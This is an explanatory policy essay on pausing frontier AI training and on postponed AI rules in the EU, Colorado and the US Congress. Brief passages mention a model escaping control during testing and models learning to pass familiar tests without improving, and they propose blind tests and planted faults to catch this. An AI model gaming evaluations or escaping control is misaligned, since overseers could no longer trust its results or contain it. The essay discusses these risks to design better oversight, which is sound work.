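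If the AI Futures Project is right, though, the delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days of progress and so barely affects its position in the race. Critics cannot consistently say both that the six-week delay will achieve nothing because research continues and that it will give up the lead. The objection about losing the lead is much stronger for a long wait that only some developers observe. A 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of a 6-to-12-month American lead if Chinese developers kept their usual pace.

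An American slowdown might also slow Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project argues that it would, because they train models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods. The risk of theft also gives companies a reason to improve security before they train something worth stealing, which is one of Anthropic's stated purposes. But nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American work, so it would be risky to count on a Chinese slowdown during a long delay.

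American companies could remove the domestic part of the problem by agreeing on a common pace. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on the labs to negotiate one immediately and let third parties verify it. However, antitrust law limits what rivals can agree on, and a joint decision to delay better products looks a lot like the behavior it forbids. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. A waiting period set by statute avoids most of this difficulty, since each company would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with its competitors.

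Even a delay that every developer observed could end with a sudden jump in capability. Companies may keep finding better methods and buying chips during the delay, and the first large training run afterward would use all of them at once. By the estimates Barnett cites, if companies stopped big training runs for a year but continued other research, the same chips would become 3 to 60 times as effective for training. Researchers would then have to assess a model that differed much more from those they had already tested.

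annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes for this reason to let training continue and restrict only the use of new models. Testers would meet each model as it appeared, and no large stock of untried improvements would build up. If a 60-day wait ended suddenly, the company would switch to a model about half a doubling ahead of the one it had been using. The drawback is that the more capable model would exist during the wait, so a thief could steal it or it could escape control during testing.

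### Who gains from a wait

Other critics suspect that the companies want delay on their own terms. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but argued that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

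Karpf's most specific objection concerns the evaluators who would work inside AI companies, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Karpf replies that banks cooperate because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what company colleagues earn will probably apply for a job there eventually, and one whom the company pays well is hardly independent. This argument is strong against voluntary evaluation but weaker against Amodei's November proposal, which would make evaluators compulsory.

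A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, and that leaked in October, is better evidence for Karpf's suspicion. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. Six weeks later Amodei asked for stronger powers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes with approval that he also said states should mostly be free to go further than federal law, and that following AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits. The criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or the company may ask for more in public than in private. The bills its lobbyists support in 2027 will be better evidence than the draft bill or Amodei's essay.

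The effect of a compulsory wait on competition would depend on how the law defined a covered model. If every company had to wait after improving on its own previous model, the leader and its followers would all slow down, and the leader would probably keep its place. If the wait applied only to models beyond the best in the industry, the leader would wait while its followers caught up. This second rule would put Anthropic at a disadvantage for as long as it stayed in front. Large companies would find either rule easier to follow than small companies would, since they can afford the tests and lawyers.

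A delay in releasing models can favor a company more clearly. Anthropic's pause keeps its new frontier models from the general public, but the company can use them in its own research after 14 days. It could then pull further ahead with models that few outsiders have examined. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcast host who interviews AI researchers, proposes reversing the order. He would let a company use a model to build its successor only after the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He argues that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to put in charge of designing the next one.

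Patel's rule would let millions of users look for faults that company testers missed, and it would remove the advantage of secrecy. It would also let foreign rivals train on the outputs of the best American models, although he suggests that public versions could refuse to help with advanced AI research. Some dangers also differ between internal use and public release. A model might be honest and easy to control but know enough biology to help a terrorist, so a company could reasonably use it internally while keeping it from the public.

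### What a wait has to produce

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period ends on a fixed date regardless of what researchers find, much as the FDA's 60-day review period did in 1960. The speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend would instead rise only as the evidence improved. A fixed wait can work this way only if someone can extend it when a test fails or does not finish.

The length of a waiting period matters because some faults take time to appear. If a fault shows up by chance about once in every 30 days of testing, a 14-day test would find it 37% of the time, a 60-day test 86% and a 90-day test 95%. In the worked example of an irreversible harm, waiting was better only if the test caught more than 83% of dangers, so on these invented numbers 60 days would be enough and 14 would not. Running many copies at once would help find faults that any copy can show, but it would help less with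 problems that develop over weeks, such as those involving a model's memory or large groups of agents. annawang expects these slower problems to become more common.

annawang also suggests a way to check that a company really waits. Before testing, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights, which changes if the model changes. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. In an emergency the auditor could release one version early to deal with a particular incident. The auditor would also need to see how staff were using the model, because the hash proves which version they tested and when, but not what else they did with it.

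Since Anthropic will decide for itself whether its progress by January is good enough, outsiders need evidence they can check. Constantin reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. The number shows that work was done, but not whether a skilled thief could still steal the weights. Anthropic could test this better by hiring outside experts to attempt the theft before and after the delay, and publishing whether methods that succeeded in November still worked in January.

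Before the wait begins, a company could publish the alignment tests it plans to run and the results that would make it extend the wait, retrain the model or abandon it. After the wait, it would report which tests it had finished and what it had fixed. Independent evaluators could then check the repaired model for the same faults, using tests the developers had not seen, because a model can learn to pass a familiar test without improving. If every model passed every test for several generations and no finding led to a change, the tests would probably be too easy. Evaluators could check this by planting a known fault in a copy of the model and seeing whether the company's testers caught it.

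OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree to stay within certain limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One of the limits would be on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support limiting perplexity but consider it weaker than other proposals, partly because a company could manipulate the measure. Pachocki noted that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and does not capture progress made after pretraining. The milestone would have to be as measurable as the limit, or companies could declare it met when they wanted to move on.

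Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. If Anthropic meets that deadline, the auditors could examine the security and alignment work before the company decides in January whether to start the training run or extend the delay.

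## Postponing AI rules until standards and evidence exist

The waiting periods in the previous section hold back a model while people test it. Governments have also postponed rules for AI systems while letting companies sell them. The European Union, Colorado and members of the US Congress have all tried this since 2025. Like people who argue for delaying a technology, they expect time to bring better information and fear a mistake that is hard to undo, but the mistake they fear is a bad law.

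### The European Union's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with duties that start in stages. The heaviest apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems: AI used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, lending or policing, and AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Suppliers must manage the risks of these systems, check the training data for bias, keep records and make sure people can supervise them.

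The Act states these duties in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies turn them into procedures companies can follow. If a company follows an official standard, regulators presume it complies. Without standards, each company has to guess what a regulator will accept.

The standards were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. One aim was to give companies standards and guidelines before the requirements applied, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have started.

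| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used for sensitive purposes | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

In the preamble, legislators blamed the postponement on missing standards and on member states that had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They concluded that keeping the original date could raise costs too much to be justified. Companies did not cause the member states' delays, but they have some influence over how late the standards are because their experts help to write them.

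In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for more, calling for a two-year pause and complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapping. That November more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions objected to the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, which they saw as deregulation presented as simplification.

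The exemption for systems already on the market supports the critics. A high-risk system launched before the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling one unit in time exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Software changes often, so many systems will lose the exemption. But the postponement gives companies another 16 months to launch exempt products and an incentive to launch them before the duties start.

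The condition for ending the delay also changed during the negotiations. Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes a Commission draft that tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards. The final text sets fixed dates instead, which makes planning easier for companies but means the duties will not start earlier if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same argument for postponement in 2027. The Commission must publish guidelines for AI in regulated products by August 1, 2027, but having the other support ready in time is only a recommendation in the preamble.

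While postponing other rules, legislators added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and both bans took effect on December 2, 2026. A victim cannot recall such an image once it has spread, so the option argument favors acting quickly here. The same regulation weakened a duty that was already in force. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

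### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed the first state law on the use of AI in major decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk management programs and assess the impact of their systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it started in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). They failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they agreed only to move the start to June 2026.

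*Colorado Act Legislation*, a memo from the law firm Taft, reports that many in the technology industry expected companies to avoid doing business in Colorado because of the law. Nobody could test this prediction because the law never took effect.

The 2025 postponement did not assign anyone to fix the law, and Polis set up a working group to do so in October. Legislators adopted the group's March 2026 proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Polis signed the replacement on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending lawsuit could delay the law again.

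*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the change, lists what legislators removed: the duty of care, risk programs, impact assessments and reports to the state's attorney general. Companies must still tell people when an automated system has influenced a major decision about them. People can correct wrong information and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

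The new law may well be better, since a simple rule that companies follow can protect people more than an elaborate one they cannot interpret. But Colorado's legislators did not learn this from experience, because they dropped the old duties before any company had to perform them. The National Institutes of Health, by contrast, relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines after experiments had shown that the danger was small. The impact assessments and reports that Colorado dropped could have shown the attorney general which systems discriminated and what compliance cost. A notice to a rejected job applicant covers only one decision, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether there is a pattern of discrimination.

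### Federal attempts to stop state rules

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. Their provision in President Trump's tax and spending bill would have covered laws on sexual and political deepfakes, as Duffy reported in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*. Senate Republicans tied the provision to federal broadband funding. It was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Some technology leaders argued that companies need one federal law instead of differing state laws.

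The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release about the Democratic senator who helped lead the opposition, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and research groups on the left and right among the moratorium's opponents. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise, a five-year moratorium with exemptions for some state laws, but the deal collapsed, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. On July 1 the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

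The bar had an end date, but it did not commit Congress to writing the federal law that was supposed to replace the patchwork of state laws. Companies would also have had less reason to want a federal law once the states could not act.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the other means the administration then tried. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

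The Colorado suit shows how litigation can hold back a rule without a verdict. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join two weeks later. The department argued that the state violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Three days later, a magistrate judge froze enforcement at the parties' joint request, according to LawFuel. The legislature replaced the law before any court had ruled on it, and xAI, like Cape Wind's opponents, got much of what it wanted.

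In August the Justice Department backed another xAI lawsuit, this one against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" people in photographs (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The EU was about to ban similar tools. The threat of lawsuits has not generally stopped states from regulating AI, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so.

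Proposals in Congress have become narrower. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed replacing the ban with a federal minimum that leaves more protective state laws in place.

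### Rules that come too early or too late

The best argument for postponing a rule is that an early one locks in the wrong requirements. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei supports this with Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. He writes that when a company commits to a rigid list of requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of its compliance work, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. Laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies. Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma to support postponing rules.

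Waiting to write a rule can therefore have option value too. Suppose a good rule would prevent 10 units of harm a year and cost companies 4 units a year. A rule written today has a 50% chance of targeting the wrong problem. In that case, it would prevent nothing for a year, cost companies 4, and cost another 6 to replace. Writing the rule now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −2 in the first year and 10 − 4 = 6 in the second, or 4 in total.

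Now suppose that legislators wait a year. If they learn what to write, they get 0 during the wait and 6 afterward, which is 2 more than they would get by acting now. If they learn nothing, they take the same gamble a year later and get 0 and then −2, which is 6 less than acting now. Waiting is better only if the chance of learning what to write exceeds 75%. The figures are invented, but they show why "the rule is not ready" is a poor argument for delay unless someone is working on the rule.

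Practices also settle while legislators wait. In this example, if a year of settled habits adds more than 2 to the cost of the later rule, waiting is no longer better, even when legislators are certain to learn. Employers build hiring around a tool, suppliers sign long contracts, and then both resist a rule that would have been cheap to meet at the start. The television freeze went wrong this way because the public kept buying sets that could not receive the new channels.

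Repeated postponement also weakens the next deadline. Companies that prepared for Colorado's February 2026 date spent money on duties that no longer exist, and companies have probably noticed that ignoring the date was cheaper. Standards may also need revision before they apply. If the length of software tasks that models can complete keeps doubling about every 110 days, the rate METR reported in November 2026, it will grow about twentyfold during the EU's 16-month delay, and a standard written for the systems of 2026 may be out of date.

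Amodei describes a middle course that Anthropic took in 2023 and 2024, when it was hard to say what a detailed safety law should require. The company favored transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Mistakes in such a law do little harm, and the law produces evidence for writing a better one. Anthropic supported laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois.

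Amodei now thinks that transparency is no longer enough and that even policymakers' recent steps are at least a year behind the technology. He wants outside testers to examine the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants the government to be able to block a model that fails. His main evidence is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He does not cite any report filed under the transparency laws, which is some reason to doubt that the laws taught governments as much as he had hoped. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the rules, but in asking for binding tests on its own products, Anthropic is at least arguing against its short-term convenience.

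### Holding back the technology or holding back the rule

Delaying a technology costs its developer money, and the developer knows it. Would-be users also lose, though less visibly. Postponing a rule lets the developer keep earning money while the risk falls on the people its system judges or harms. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved. Critics of slow drug approval complain that nobody speaks for the patients who die waiting, and the same complaint applies to people harmed before an AI rule takes effect. In both cases, officials hear from developers, who want faster approval or later rules, but hear little from the people harmed by the delay.

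When a rule is postponed, the technology stays in use, and people can learn things from its use that they couldn't learn in a laboratory. But this requires someone to record what happens, and Colorado dropped the reports that would have done so. The EU, by contrast, was waiting mainly for committees to finish their standards, which they could have done whether or not companies were selling unchecked systems.

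The two kinds of waiting also differ in what happens when time runs out and nobody has acted.

| What waits | What continues meanwhile | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1960 | Patients take other sedatives | The drug goes on sale |
| New York data center permits | Existing data centers run | The freeze lasts until the state finishes its study |
| EU high-risk duties | Companies sell systems without meeting the duties | The duties start, but earlier systems stay exempt |
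| Colorado's replacement law | Companies automate decisions without its duties | The law starts in January 2027 |
| State AI laws under the proposed ten-year bar | Companies sell AI under few enforceable state rules | States regain their powers after ten years, perhaps with no federal law |

A default is safe if people stay protected when no one acts. By that measure the EU and Colorado chose well, because their rules start automatically unless someone stops them. But Colorado's legislators postponed the start date in 2025 and again in 2026, and the EU changed its date in the last week. Frances Kelsey had to justify each further 60 days of delay on thalidomide, whereas legislators can postpone a rule with a single vote, and the companies that benefit have a strong incentive to help them win it.

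A postponement would be less risky if some duties still took effect on the original date. Legislators could require companies to report serious failures and keep records from then, since neither duty depends on a finished technical standard. They could also set a final compliance date for every exempt system, as the EU did for public authorities, so that products launched during the delay would not stay exempt permanently.
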